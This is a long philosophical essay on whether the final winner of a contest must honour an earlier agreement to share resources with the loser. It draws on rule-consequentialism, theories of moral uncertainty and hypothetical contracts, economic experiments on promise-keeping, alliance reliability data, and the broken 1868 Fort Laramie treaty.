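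Hooker replies that people have to learn the rules, and that rules with many exceptions are hard to learn and easy to abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a simple code is worth *n* once people accept it, and a more demanding code is worth *n* + 5. Teaching the code subtracts 1 from the value of the simple code and 7 from that of the demanding one. The simple code is therefore better overall, at *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2, although following it sometimes leads to worse acts.

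A winner's exception stays out of the code because of its effect on everyone who might sign. The exception would be easy to learn, since "unless you have won for good" is only six words long. But rule-consequentialists usually require that the code be public, so B would know about the exception and would expect nothing if it lost. If the exception were secret, A would have to hide it from its own leaders, teachers and children until the contest was over.

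Hooker's reply might also fail if learning became so easy that people could absorb a code with ten thousand clauses overnight, because they could then learn very fine exceptions. Woollard (2022) notes in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that Hooker's formula leaves out generations that come after such a development. So a winner couldn't redesign its schools after its victory and claim that a more complicated code had released it from the agreement. But it might fairly ask why the learning limits of earlier generations should still decide what is right.

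J. J. C. Smart objected that following a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good is "rule worship". A final winner is an especially good example for his objection, because the benefits of trust have already arrived, nobody will need the rule for guidance again, and A can see what it would gain by breaking it.

*Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker, 2026) still discusses both objections, along with the charge that the theory is incoherent. The charge assumes that a rule-consequentialist's overriding aim must be to do as much good as possible, which would make it strange to prefer a rule that does less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that such a person may instead aim to act in ways that are impartially defensible, and may think that following the best general rules is how to do so. A winner with this aim can share without worshipping the rule, but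 Smart's complaint still applies to a winner that wants to maximize the good.

### Whether losing half the future is a disaster

Hooker also avoids the worst forms of rule worship by including a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do so. A winner might use this rule to justify breaking the agreement. A total utilitarian that shares half its resources may think it is giving up half of all the happy lives that could ever exist, which sounds like a disaster.

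The threshold for what counts as a disaster is lower for promises than for most other obligations. Hooker says it takes a far smaller disaster to justify breaking a promise than seriously injuring someone. Woollard agrees that there can't be a single threshold for every rule. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, but if it always counted, people would be allowed to cut off a stranger's legs to save someone else.

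*How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) offers some support for counting the loss of future lives. Hooker had argued that the rule to prevent disasters can demand only so much of people, because a more demanding rule is harder to teach. The paper argues that this limit doesn't apply to reducing the risk of human extinction. It assumes that at least 10^16 people could live in the future, so lowering the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 100 billion lives in expectation. On the same assumption, a linear winner that gave away one millionth of the future would give up 10 billion lives. If each forgone life counts like a death, keeping even so small a promise would be a disaster.

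But failing to create people is different from letting them die. The paper accepts that its argument about extra lives won't persuade anyone who thinks there is no moral reason to create a person just because the person would be happy. By sharing, A also doesn't cause extinction. It leaves half the resources with B, which may value its plans for them as much as A values its own.

Leonard Kahn's *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013) suggests a better way to decide. As Woollard explains it, something counts as a disaster if letting everyone break the rule to prevent it would have better results than forbidding them to. A therefore has to consider not only its own 5,000 units but also what would happen if every winner could keep everything whenever sharing would halve what it could achieve.

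Every linear winner that promised half, and that sees no value in the losers' plans, could then use the exception. Linear rivals would foresee this and might return to racing, and each would lose about 1,000 units on average. By Kahn's test, what a winner ordinarily gives up by keeping the agreement is not a disaster, however large the stock is, because the agreement was worth making only if winners accepted that loss.

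The exception would do less damage if few winners could use it. If only one possible winner in ten had a linear view, releasing that winner from its agreement might leave most agreements intact, since even a linear B needs only a 60% chance that its rival will share. But a winner can easily say its cause could use every unit, and its supporters will probably believe it. Once the exception was public, far more than one in ten might claim it.

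But suppose a plague strikes after A's victory, and A needs 6,000 units to keep its people alive. In a real emergency like this, the best rule would probably let A withhold 1,000 of B's units, if B could spare them, and repay them later. B could have accepted this rule in advance, since it might have needed the same help if it had won. The rule wouldn't let A keep B's other 4,000 units, because A doesn't need them to stop the plague.

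There may be no sharp line between these cases. Kahn thinks his test gives precise answers, while Woollard thinks people couldn't easily learn a code that treated saving *n* people as completely different from saving *n* − 1. She thinks that in some hard cases, breaking a rule is neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong, and regret may be more fitting than blame. That seems right for individuals, but an unclear line is dangerous when the winner alone judges whether it faces an emergency. Rivals would do better to list the emergencies in the agreement and limit how much the winner can withhold for each.

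### What the winner must already accept

A could agree with all of this and still ask why it should follow the best rules. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that people don't always have enough reason to. In one example, five trapped miners will survive only if Abe pushes one button and Beatrice then pushes another. Abe has a reason to push his button if he can get Beatrice to push hers, but pushing it is pointless if she won't push hers and he has no way of reaching her. Portmore concludes that the good results of a set of acts give someone a reason to do their part only if they can ensure that the whole set happens.

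A can't bring about general acceptance of a rule. It can't make other possible winners share, and it can't change how willing B was to sign. The peace that justified the rule has already happened, whatever A does now. If Portmore is right, the good results of everyone's accepting the rule don't give A a reason to hand over anything now.

Portmore also argues that people's other reasons for following the best rules in such cases aren't strong enough. His main example is someone making sacrifices to prevent a climate disaster that will happen anyway because nobody else is making sacrifices. A's position differs because B did its part and would benefit if A handed over the units. But if A shares because B kept the agreement, A is acting on fairness or on B's right to its share, and A could do that without rule-consequentialism.

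Christopher Woodard offers rule-consequentialists a more direct reply. He argues that some rules in the best code specify what people have reason to do. On this view, A has a reason to share because it promised, and general acceptance explains why promises provide reasons. A doesn't need to bring about general acceptance to have that reason. The reply works only if A already thinks its reasons can come from such a code, rather than from what its own acts achieve.

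A's reason for accepting the theory therefore matters. If A adopted it because accepting good rules leads to better results, A can abandon it when A's own acceptance no longer has that effect. Winning does not change the evidence for the theory, however, if A adopted it because it best explains why lying, stealing and breaking promises are wrong.

Others reach the theory by asking which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A and B were partly in that position when they signed. If the winner thinks fair choices of that kind have authority, it has a strong reason to share. Before signing, B could look for signs that A thinks this way, such as whether A has ever kept an agreement that left it worse off and defended this by saying it would have expected the same from the other side.

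## Whether learning more releases the winner

When A and B signed the agreement, neither knew who would win. A now knows that it won, and it may also have learned how much there is to divide or become convinced that its values are correct. It could argue that the agreement depended on ignorance, and that a promise made in ignorance shouldn't bind anyone who has since learned the truth.

Learning that it won gives A the weakest excuse for breaking the agreement, since the agreement provided for that outcome. An insurer can't refuse to pay for a burnt house just because it now knows which house burned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* explains that people can be liable for breaking a contract even if they were not at fault, and that the law in effect makes them insure what performance was worth to the other party. People who make a promise therefore take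 on the risk of bad luck.

### A larger stock than anyone expected

Suppose A and B thought they were dividing 10,000 units, and the stock turns out to be 10 billion. If a race would still have destroyed a fifth of the stock, A would have had the same reasons to sign had it known the true size, though it might now say that it would never have promised half of so much. On the diminishing view, racing for 10 billion units is worth 4.95 and an even share is worth 9.70. On the linear view, racing is worth about 4 billion and an even share is worth 5 billion.

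A can complain only that it might have bargained harder. If B has a diminishing view, it would have accepted anything above about 89 units out of 10,000 (0.9%), or about 89,000 out of 10 billion (less than 0.001%). A linear A that had known this could have pushed for far better terms, but that doesn't show that it would have refused the terms it got.

Parties can also make a deal about the size of the stock. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the stock is large and 10 if it is small, and both outcomes are equally likely. Annie values units linearly and Bob values them logarithmically. Bob promises her 30 units if the stock is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. Annie's average holding rises from 55 to 66 units, while Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5. If the stock turns out to be large, Bob can't refuse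 to hand over the 30 units on the grounds that he hadn't known it would be.

### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

In 2014, Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed updateless decision theory, described a similar deal that nobody had made. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Both think it equally likely that the universe can support only about 10^120 computing operations or at least 3^^^3, which equals a tower of exponents, all 3s, trillions of levels high.

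Tom and Eve could both gain from a trade. If the universe is small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is vast, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Tom benefits as long as a dollar is worth more than ten times as much to him in a vast universe, and he thinks it is worth incomparably more, because it could help put that universe's resources to good use.

Most people feel some pull from both Tom's and Eve's views. Dai imagined such a person using a moral parliament, a model that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. Delegates who think like Tom would have traded their votes in a small universe for more votes in a vast one. The best guess when Dai wrote was that the universe is small, so delegates who think like Eve would now be in control.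 The person should then stop caring much about astronomical waste, the loss of all the good that unused cosmic resources could have done.

But Dai still cared about astronomical waste, and no delegates had actually made the deal. Should he act as if they had? Should his delegates start making such deals now, since cosmologists might still change their minds?

A donor who learns that the universe is small already has an ordinary reason to spend less on the distant future, because less is at stake there. Dai's argument goes further and gives control to the views that place the least value on the distant future. Forbidding these trades also creates a problem, because the person will then sometimes choose an option that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restated the case for acting as if the deal had been made, but accepted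 that a total utilitarian might not be persuaded.

### Contracts rewritten with present evidence

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd proposes resolving puzzles like this by imagining that each moral theory a person takes seriously owns a share of her resources, in proportion to her confidence in it. A banker who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours fighting climate change should then divide her donations 60–40. The imaginary owners can also trade and make contracts with each other.

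In one of Lloyd's examples, a person is equally confident in two theories and has 100 units to spend now on G or H. She has a 20% chance of later getting another 100 units to spend on I or J. The table shows what a unit of G, H, I or J is worth under each theory.

| | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

Left to themselves, the theories would each spend their half on what they like best. But Theory 1 thinks J is terrible, so it offers to spend its first 50 units on H instead of G. In return, Theory 2 promises to buy some I instead of J if the second batch arrives. The terms follow from what each side gains and loses:

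1. Switching 50 units from G to H costs Theory 1 50 points of value and gains Theory 2 50.
2. Each later unit switched from J to I gains Theory 1 17 points and costs Theory 2 7. Because the second batch is only 20% likely, these figures are worth 3.4 and 1.4 in advance.
3. Theory 1 therefore needs at least 14.71 switched units (50 ÷ 3.4), and Theory 2 will offer at most 35.71 (50 ÷ 1.4).
4. Lloyd's method of settling the price picks the midpoint, 25.21. Theory 1 would have bought 50 units of I anyway, which makes 75.21 in total.

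Now suppose the second batch arrives. Lloyd's Obvious Response is to follow the contract and buy 75.21 units of I. He prefers the Nonobvious Response, which is to follow the contract the theories would have made if the person had known that the second batch would arrive. Each switched unit would then give Theory 1 the full 17 points and take the full 7 from Theory 2. Theory 1 would need only 2.94 switched units, and Theory 2 would offer at most 7.14. The midpoint is 5.04, so the person should buy 55.04 units of I.

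Lloyd argues that Theory 1 shouldn't benefit from gaps in the person's earlier evidence, and that "the dead hand of her past evidence" shouldn't govern her. He says the same about her earlier moral beliefs, so if she loses confidence in Theory 1 after the contract, its claims under the contract should shrink.

This rule would let Dai go on caring about astronomical waste, because Tom's delegates would never have given up their votes in a small universe if they had known they were in one.

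### The same rule between separate parties

A could try to use Lloyd's rule against B. If both had known that A would win, B could not have got half. A might still have given B a share in return for not racing, because a race would have destroyed 2,000 units. Splitting that saving evenly would have given B about 1,000 units. A would have given B nothing if racing wasted nothing.

The rule would also cancel ordinary insurance, since nobody insures against an event once they know whether it happened. A homeowner whose house never burned down could ask for her premiums back, and an insurer could refuse to pay for a house that did.

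Lloyd's own example has the same difficulty. Theory 1 gives up 50 points for certain. If it foresaw that the contract would shrink, it would expect a 20% chance of gaining about 86 points, which is worth only about 17, and would refuse the trade. Lloyd avoids this by specifying that the imaginary owners believe contracts about later choices will be rigorously enforced. He can specify this because the owners are parts of a model, but nobody can specify what B believes. If B expected A to follow this rule, it would not count on getting 5,000 units.

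Lloyd's rule may still suit a single mind. A person's theories have a share of her resources only because she believes in them to some degree, so it makes sense for their claims to change with her beliefs. A theory doesn't stop racing or make plans because of a promise, and it doesn't suffer if the promise is broken. She also has to live with the decision herself, and she has good reason to use everything she knows. B's claim, by contrast, comes from A's promise, and B has its own life to lead with its share.

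The comparison with real bargainers can make the rule look less natural. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant ask what the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan would do if they had to decide together which trapped animals to save. They suggest that someone torn between the two men's theories should make the theories cooperate as the men themselves would. But if Singer had given up something important to him in a bargain with Kagan, he would expect Kagan to honour his side of it even after the facts became clear.

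### Deals that someone made and deals that someone would have made

Lloyd's rule replaces the parties' actual contract with one they would have made. Legal and political philosophers have long doubted that a hypothetical contract can bind anyone. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all." Dworkin accepted that the reasons someone would have had for agreeing to a rule might also make it fair to enforce, but he thought the fact that they would have agreed adds nothing to those reasons.

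Stark distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent to something that may never happen. When you agree to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still being repaired, you have actually agreed, even though you don't yet know whether she will need the lift. A made this kind of promise when it agreed to share if it won. Tom's and Eve's delegates promised nothing, so someone who refuses to act on their imaginary deal can consistently insist that A keep its real one.

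Stark defends some uses of hypothetical consent. She points out that most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people, don't depend on anyone's consent. A theory that asks what rules people would accept may therefore explain those duties without claiming that anyone actually accepted them. Such a theory could explain why winners in general ought to share, but B doesn't need it to show that A made a promise.

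In a 2018 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky suggested using hypothetical deals in the opposite way from Lloyd. He was deciding how to divide money between worldviews, such as one focused on the long-term future and others focused on helping people or animals sooner. He imagined them agreeing that the long-term view would get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. They had never made this deal, but Open Philanthropy could "enforce" it by asking what they would have agreed to before anyone had looked into the risks.

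Karnofsky called such deals fairness agreements. They appealed to him because they send money to the worldviews with unusually good opportunities, and he expected the long-term view to do well from them. He also said he was unsure how to identify them in practice. One difficulty is deciding how much the imagined parties know when they bargain. Eve's side ends up in control of the small universe if she and Tom bargain before learning anything about cosmology, but gains nothing if they bargain afterwards. A and B don't have this problem, because they signed on a particular day with the evidence they had.

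### Becoming certain of one's own values

Suppose A uses its new resources to study ethics and concludes that its own values are correct. If it was already certain of this when it signed the agreement, it has learned nothing that could release it. If it was unsure, the discovery may remove one of its reasons to share. On Lloyd's theory, a winner that is 20% confident in B's values should spend about 2,000 of its 10,000 units on B's aims even if it never promised B anything. That reason disappears if its confidence in B's values falls to zero. But A's promise to give B half wasn't based on thinking B's values were 50% likely to be right, so A's new confidence in its own values doesn't affect the promise.

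A could have asked for a different agreement. Forethought describes deals whose terms depend on which moral view turns out to be right. For example, Ava and Ben each start with 50 units of resources, whichever view is right. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a view like total utilitarianism is correct, in which case each unit can do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care which view is correct. He promises Ava all 50 of his units if that view is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. By her standards, the expected value of her resources nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4.

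Someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. Forethought suggests that the parties agree in advance on an AI model to do this, on the wording of the question and on tests of the model's fairness and rigour. If the model can't reach a conclusion, the deal is void. A's own scholars can't replace such an arbiter because they work for the winner.

Such a clause could also tempt both sides for incompatible reasons, since each would expect to win. Lloyd imagines a person who can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which moral theory is true. Each theory she considers favors paying, because if that theory is true, the oracle is certain to pick it. A and B might likewise agree to give everything to whichever of them an arbiter finds to be right. On the diminishing view, each would value this deal at 4.00, compared with 3.70 for an even split. An onlooker who thought each had an even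 chance of being right would value it at only 2.00.

### What an informed onlooker would choose

A could also say that B's consent never counted for much, because both of them signed without knowing what they were agreeing to. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) make the most careful version of this kind of objection in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. In their example, Adam and Bill are ten years old and about to go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can give them one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second gives one boy, chosen by chance, excellent sight, worth 1, and leaves the other boy with a severe impairment, worth 0.65.

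The risky medicine is better for each boy on average, at 0.825. But Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which boy would be the unlucky one, whether that was Bill or Adam, she would choose the equal medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because someone who knows they would prefer the same option whatever they learned should already prefer it.

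They also explain why the guardians' agreement can't justify giving the boys the risky medicine. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she could hardly defend the choice to him by saying that his guardian, who didn't know this, had approved it. Even when nobody knows who will lose, she can work out that fully informed guardians would disagree.

The principle doesn't help A, though A might say the same about B, which would not have agreed to race or share on equal terms if it had known its chances. A would have preferred to promise nothing if it had known that it would win, but would have wanted the agreement if it had known that it would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their principle gives no guidance when the better choice depends on what one would learn.

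For an onlooker like Teresa, the principle supports sharing. Someone who cares especially about the worse-off party will prefer an even split whoever wins. An onlooker who only adds up the units will be indifferent, unless sharing also prevents a wasteful race.

A could answer that B at least had a fair chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss the view that an unequal outcome is less unfair if everyone had the same chance of coming out ahead. But if A was always going to renege and B was always going to share, their chances were unequal, because only A could have ended up with everything.

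Teresa also hadn't promised anyone anything, and the medicines were hers to give. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that she might have to act differently if the boys' families had appointed her as their agent. By the same reasoning, an arbiter appointed by A and B should start from the terms they gave it.

### Mistakes and regrets

Learning more should sometimes release a party from an agreement. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers that Russia's government distributed to its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Citizens who later understood what they had sold had more to regret than an unlucky bet, because they hadn't understood the trade when they made it.

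Courts release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but rarely because of poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests going further with early deals about the future. The parties could agree that a future AI model will void a deal if one of them seriously misjudged it, given what they could have known when they signed.

An arbiter can tell a mistake of this kind from mere regret by asking whether A's complaint would have been just as good the day after signing, before anyone knew who would win. Suppose A's analysts had evidence that its chance of winning was 80%, but calculated 50% because of an arithmetic mistake. If A is linear, it would have expected 6,400 units from a race and should not have accepted 5,000, so its complaint is valid. If A has a diminishing view, its complaint is not valid, because the race would have been worth only about 1,300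 guaranteed units to it.

The arbiter must also ignore the fact that A won. If A's chance of winning was equally likely to have been 50% or 80%, its victory raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 62%. Every winner could make this argument, and a clause that allowed it would release many winners that had just been lucky.

Forethought also proposes capping how much anyone can commit in an early deal, perhaps at 10% of what they will eventually own. A winner that had made a terrible mistake would then lose at most 1,000 of its 10,000 units. On the diminishing view, the smaller promise would preserve about 87% of the gain from an even split if it still prevented a race.

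Even a real mistake doesn't entitle A to keep everything, because B gave up its chance to race. If both sides have linear views and A's chance was really 80%, A would have insisted on at least 6,400 units and B on at least 1,600. An arbiter who corrected the mistake would therefore award B between 1,600 and 3,600 units.

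## How people and states behave once they have won

No party has ever won control of everything and then had to decide whether to share it with its former rivals. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people divide small sums of money, and from governments' decisions to keep or break treaties after the balance of power has shifted. Experimenters know exactly what everyone promised and how much money it costs to keep the promise, but the stakes are tiny. Treaties involve much larger stakes, but it is harder to tell why a government kept or broke one.

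### Agreements made before anyone knows their role

In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015) ran an experiment that closely resembles the sharing agreement. They put 332 students in Milan and Trento into groups of four and gave each group 60 tokens to divide, worth €30 in all. Three of the four each chose to take 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth got whatever they left, which was nothing if all three took 20.

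Some groups first had to agree unanimously on a rule for dividing the tokens. They voted anonymously, before a random draw assigned the roles, and a group that could not agree within ten votes did not get to play. Nothing forced anyone to follow the rule afterwards. The three active players decided separately, the fourth could not retaliate, and they played only once.

All 69 groups that voted reached an agreement, and 63 of them chose equal shares of 15. The table compares active players who had made no agreement (42) with those who had made one and stayed in the same group (54).

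| Tokens an active player took | No agreement | After an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 37% |
| 18 | about 21% | about 17% |
| 15 | under 5% | 46% |
| Average left for the fourth player | about 2 tokens | about 8 tokens |

So about half of the active players kept the agreement. Nearly every group had promised the fourth player 15 tokens. That player got about four times as much as without an agreement, but only a little more than half of what the others had promised.

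An active player who took 15 tokens instead of 20 gave up €2.50. Keeping the agreement was therefore worth at least €2.50 to these players, but we can't tell how much more. So we also can't tell whether people give a promise more weight when more is at stake, as they would have to in order to keep a promise of 5,000 units.

Players mostly did what they expected the other active players to do. Once Faillo and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the agreement had no further detectable effect on what players took. If a player's prediction of what the others would do conflicted with her idea of what they thought was right, she tended to follow the prediction. Faillo and colleagues asked about expectations only after the players had chosen, so some who took 20 tokens may have excused themselves by assuming everyone else had done the same. A statistical test suggested the expectations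 came first, but it depends on the assumptions of the researchers' model.

A sole winner doesn't have to consider whether other winners will keep the agreement, but if A's side consists of several ministries or factions, each may hand over its part of B's share only if it expects the others to do the same. B would then be more likely to receive its share if they all had to hand over their parts publicly and at the same time.

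In two other versions of the experiment, one active player moved to a different group after the vote. Only 44% then kept to the agreed rule when everyone knew what the newcomer's old group had chosen, and 39% when the newcomer's new partners did not know. With 54 to 87 active players in each version, these drops could be due to chance, although players' expectations of one another fell more clearly. If the effect is real, it is a bad sign for agreements that outlast the people who made them, because a government that takes office after the signing is in the newcomer's position, even if it believes in the same rule.

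In a related experiment on climate agreements, players decided in sequence, like generations using the same resources. *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* (Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo, 2021) found that people who did not know their position readily agreed on a sustainable path, but that even small incentives to defect made compliance uncertain.

Nobody in the token experiment had done anything to earn the money, and people may feel differently about winnings they think they deserve. *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice*, a 2025 paper, describes a later study in which people who deliberated behind a veil of ignorance about unequal starting positions tended to choose principles that cancelled arbitrary inequalities. A winner that attributes its victory to its own courage or good judgement won't regard the inequality as arbitrary. The students also had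 no reason to think that the fourth player would use €7.50 to do something terrible, whereas a winner with totalizing values may think the losers would do something terrible with their share.

### Whether people care about the promise or the disappointment

In an experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), one player could trust another, who could then cooperate or keep more of the money. When second players could send a message beforehand, many promised to cooperate, and more second players cooperated than when they couldn't send one. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt aversion, which Faillo and colleagues summarise as the theory that people feel guilty if they don't do what they think others expect of them.

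Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested whether guilt was the whole explanation by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner did not know about the switch, so if someone else had promised to cooperate with her, she had as much reason to expect cooperation as the original partner. Players were still less likely to cooperate with her than with their original partner, although people who only wanted to avoid disappointing others should have treated both the same. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own promises for the sake of keeping them.

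Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) later varied how much the recipient of a promise could reasonably expect. People who had made promises were more generous when they thought the recipient expected more, so both motives seem to be real.

If A's leaders want only to avoid disappointing B, they will feel little pressure to share with a rival that never believed them. If they want to keep their word, B's scepticism matters less, but a change of leadership matters more, because Vanberg's players felt less bound by a promise somebody else made. Both are also motives of individuals who know what they promised and to whom. In a large government, the official who signs the order to keep B's units may never have met anyone from B, and may feel that someone else made the decision.

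### Sharing by people who have been lucky

Selten and Ockenfels, in *An Experimental Solidarity Game* (1998), put 120 people into groups of three. Each person had a two in three chance of winning 10 German marks and otherwise got nothing. Before the draw, everyone decided how much they would give to one loser, or to each of two losers, if they won. The great majority offered substantial gifts, although their choices were anonymous and nobody's gift depended on what the others had offered.

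These people decided before they knew whether they had won, and they could not change their minds afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that people like the idea of sharing future winnings, even without an exchange of promises, but not what they would have done once they had the money.

The most common pattern, which 36% of the players followed, was to give the same total to one loser as to two. That is hard to explain if they mainly cared about how much each loser ended up with. They may instead have decided how much to give in total and divided it among the losers. A winner that thought like this would give each loser less if it had defeated more rivals, whatever it had promised each of them.

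Generosity also depends on where people grew up. *Types and patterns* (Ockenfels and Weimann, 1999) reports results from the solidarity game and another cooperation game, played in both parts of Germany within a decade of reunification. Students in the east behaved significantly more selfishly than students in the west. If students within one country differ this much, B would be unwise to predict a foreign rival's conduct from what B's own people would do.

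*Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) tested whether pairs of UCLA students share more when they are likely to meet again, as the theory of informal insurance predicts. In each round, both students received a fixed income, and one, chosen at random, received 200 extra units, worth almost $12. Either could then give units to the other. The experimenters paid everyone for only one round, chosen at random, so players could not rely on good and bad rounds averaging out.

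Full insurance would have required the lucky player to give 100 units each time. Lucky players gave about 24 units on average when each pair had an 80% chance of playing another round, and about 49 when the chance was 90%. Someone acting only out of kindness would have little reason to double their giving when the relationship was likely to last longer, so much of the sharing seems to have been strategic. Players also gave more if they were more averse to risk or if their partners had been generous at first.

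Even with a 90% chance of another round, the lucky player gave nothing in about a quarter of cases. Charness and Genicot did not test a version with no chance of another round, which would have been closest to a final victory. They point out that the solidarity game is in effect that version, and people offered gifts there too. But those people had to commit to their gifts before the draw, whereas a final winner decides afterwards.

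The theory predicted more sharing in pairs with unequal fixed incomes (20 and 120) than in pairs with equal ones (70 each), but the unequal pairs shared less. When the chance of another round was 90%, poorer players who had just received the extra 200 units gave an average of 32, compared with 55 in the equal pairs. Charness and Genicot suggest that unequal partners may find it harder to coordinate or may not see each other as members of the same group. Both problems are likely to be worse between rival value systems.

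Barr and Genicot (2008), in *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, studied villagers in Zimbabwe who already shared risks. The villagers could form groups to pool their winnings from a gamble. In some villages the experimenters enforced an equal split, and in others people could leave the group after seeing what they had won. Fewer villagers joined groups when they could leave, and the groups were smaller. As in the villages of southern India, the temptation to renege seems to have limited sharing, in this case because villagers foresaw that winners might leave.

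Surprisingly, sharing sometimes increased when the villagers had less information about who had defected. If defections are public, other villagers have to decide whether to punish a neighbour, and punishing hurts them too. Barr and Genicot also distinguish between people's own wish to keep an agreement and their fear of what others will do if they don't. After a final victory, B could rely only on the winner's own wish to keep the agreement.

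### Changing the terms after the draw

People sometimes change a decision about fairness once they learn more, even when they gain nothing by changing it. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 702 subjects that were designed to find out why. In most of them, one of 20 lottery tickets would win $10 for a poor family in Kenya. A computer had already divided ten tickets between two families, and the subject divided the other ten.

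Suppose the computer has given all of its tickets to the first family. Most people would give all ten of theirs to the second family, to make the chances even. Now suppose they learn that the winning ticket is one of the ten they handed out, but not which one. Most people would take back five of those tickets and give them to the first family, again to make the chances even. But someone who always does this gives the first family a 75% chance overall, because it wins whenever one of the computer's tickets wins, and half the time otherwise.

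In the main version, subjects changed 68% of their decisions when they unexpectedly got the chance, mostly to an even split of the tickets that could still win. When the experimenters asked another group for instructions in advance, 57% of the instructions also called for an even split later, so subjects were not simply changing their minds. People who had switched to an even split every time were more likely to want to stay free to do so than to commit to their first choice.

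Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of these people were consistently following a simple rule of treating the families equally in whatever was still undecided. A minority stuck to their first choice. They were more like the mother in an example by the economist Mark Machina, who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the loser asks her to toss it again, she refuses because he has had his chance.

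An official who followed the simple rule would probably favour giving B half of the 10,000 units if A had won by luck, but she would pay little attention to the agreement itself. If A had promised B 1%, she might want to give B more, and if A had been the underdog and had promised B 91%, she might want to give B less. Her sense of fairness would help losers whose agreement happened to match it.

The subjects also had no money of their own at stake and were given no reason to think one family more deserving than the other. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether people with something to gain would pick whichever view of fairness suited them. In an experiment they mention, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2016), players did have their own money at stake, and some changed their decisions after chance had favoured one side, though not very often. These players may have been making self-serving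 excuses, but they may also have changed their minds about what their partner would do.

### How often states keep alliances

Alliances resemble the sharing agreement in that a state promises to make a sacrifice later and no higher authority can force it to keep its word. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds estimated that states keep their alliance commitments about 75% of the time when war breaks out. She found that states were more likely to break a commitment if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Major powers were also more likely to break commitments, which she attributed to the milder consequences they face for doing so.

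*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), a later paper by Leeds, Daina Chiba and Jesse Johnson, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. The rate is lower after 1945, especially for alliances with more than two members, although a few closely related cases account for much of that drop. The figures depend heavily on what counts as a violation. In a 2023 report, FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, described the rates in recent studies as low.

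All these figures cover only alliances that a war tested. An aggressor prefers to attack a country whose allies it expects not to fight, so untested alliances may have been more reliable. But a final winner, unlike most allies, no longer needs the other side. If it puts its own chance of sharing at two-thirds because states keep two-thirds of their alliances, it is probably too optimistic.

Keeping an agreement is safer for a final winner than for most allies. Nieman and Gibler, two political scientists, argue that danger is the best predictor of broken alliances. Once they account for how threatening a state's surroundings are, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. A state that abandons an ally is often afraid of being dragged into a war it could lose. A final winner can hand over 5,000 units without any such fear, so it can't use danger as an excuse. But it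 could keep half of everything by breaking the agreement, a temptation that most allies don't face when they decide whether to join a war.

### Two treaties that the United States signed

The case of the treaties between the United States and Native American nations is closer to one in which a side has won for good. The United States signed many of them while those nations could still do it serious harm, and it later became so much stronger that nobody could make it keep them. The treaties differ from the sharing agreement because the two sides were not insuring each other against defeat, and neither had promised to divide its future winnings.

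The U.S. government broke the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which it signed in 1868 after the Lakota and their allies fought a war with the army over a chain of forts along a road to the Montana goldfields. In the treaty, the government agreed to abandon the forts and set aside a large reservation, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux. It also promised that no later surrender of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

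In 1874, an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills. The government tried to buy the hills, the Sioux refused, and the army stopped keeping miners out. War followed in 1876. By then, hunters had killed most of the bison and many Sioux depended on government rations, so Congress threatened to cut off the rations unless the Sioux gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress took the land in 1877.

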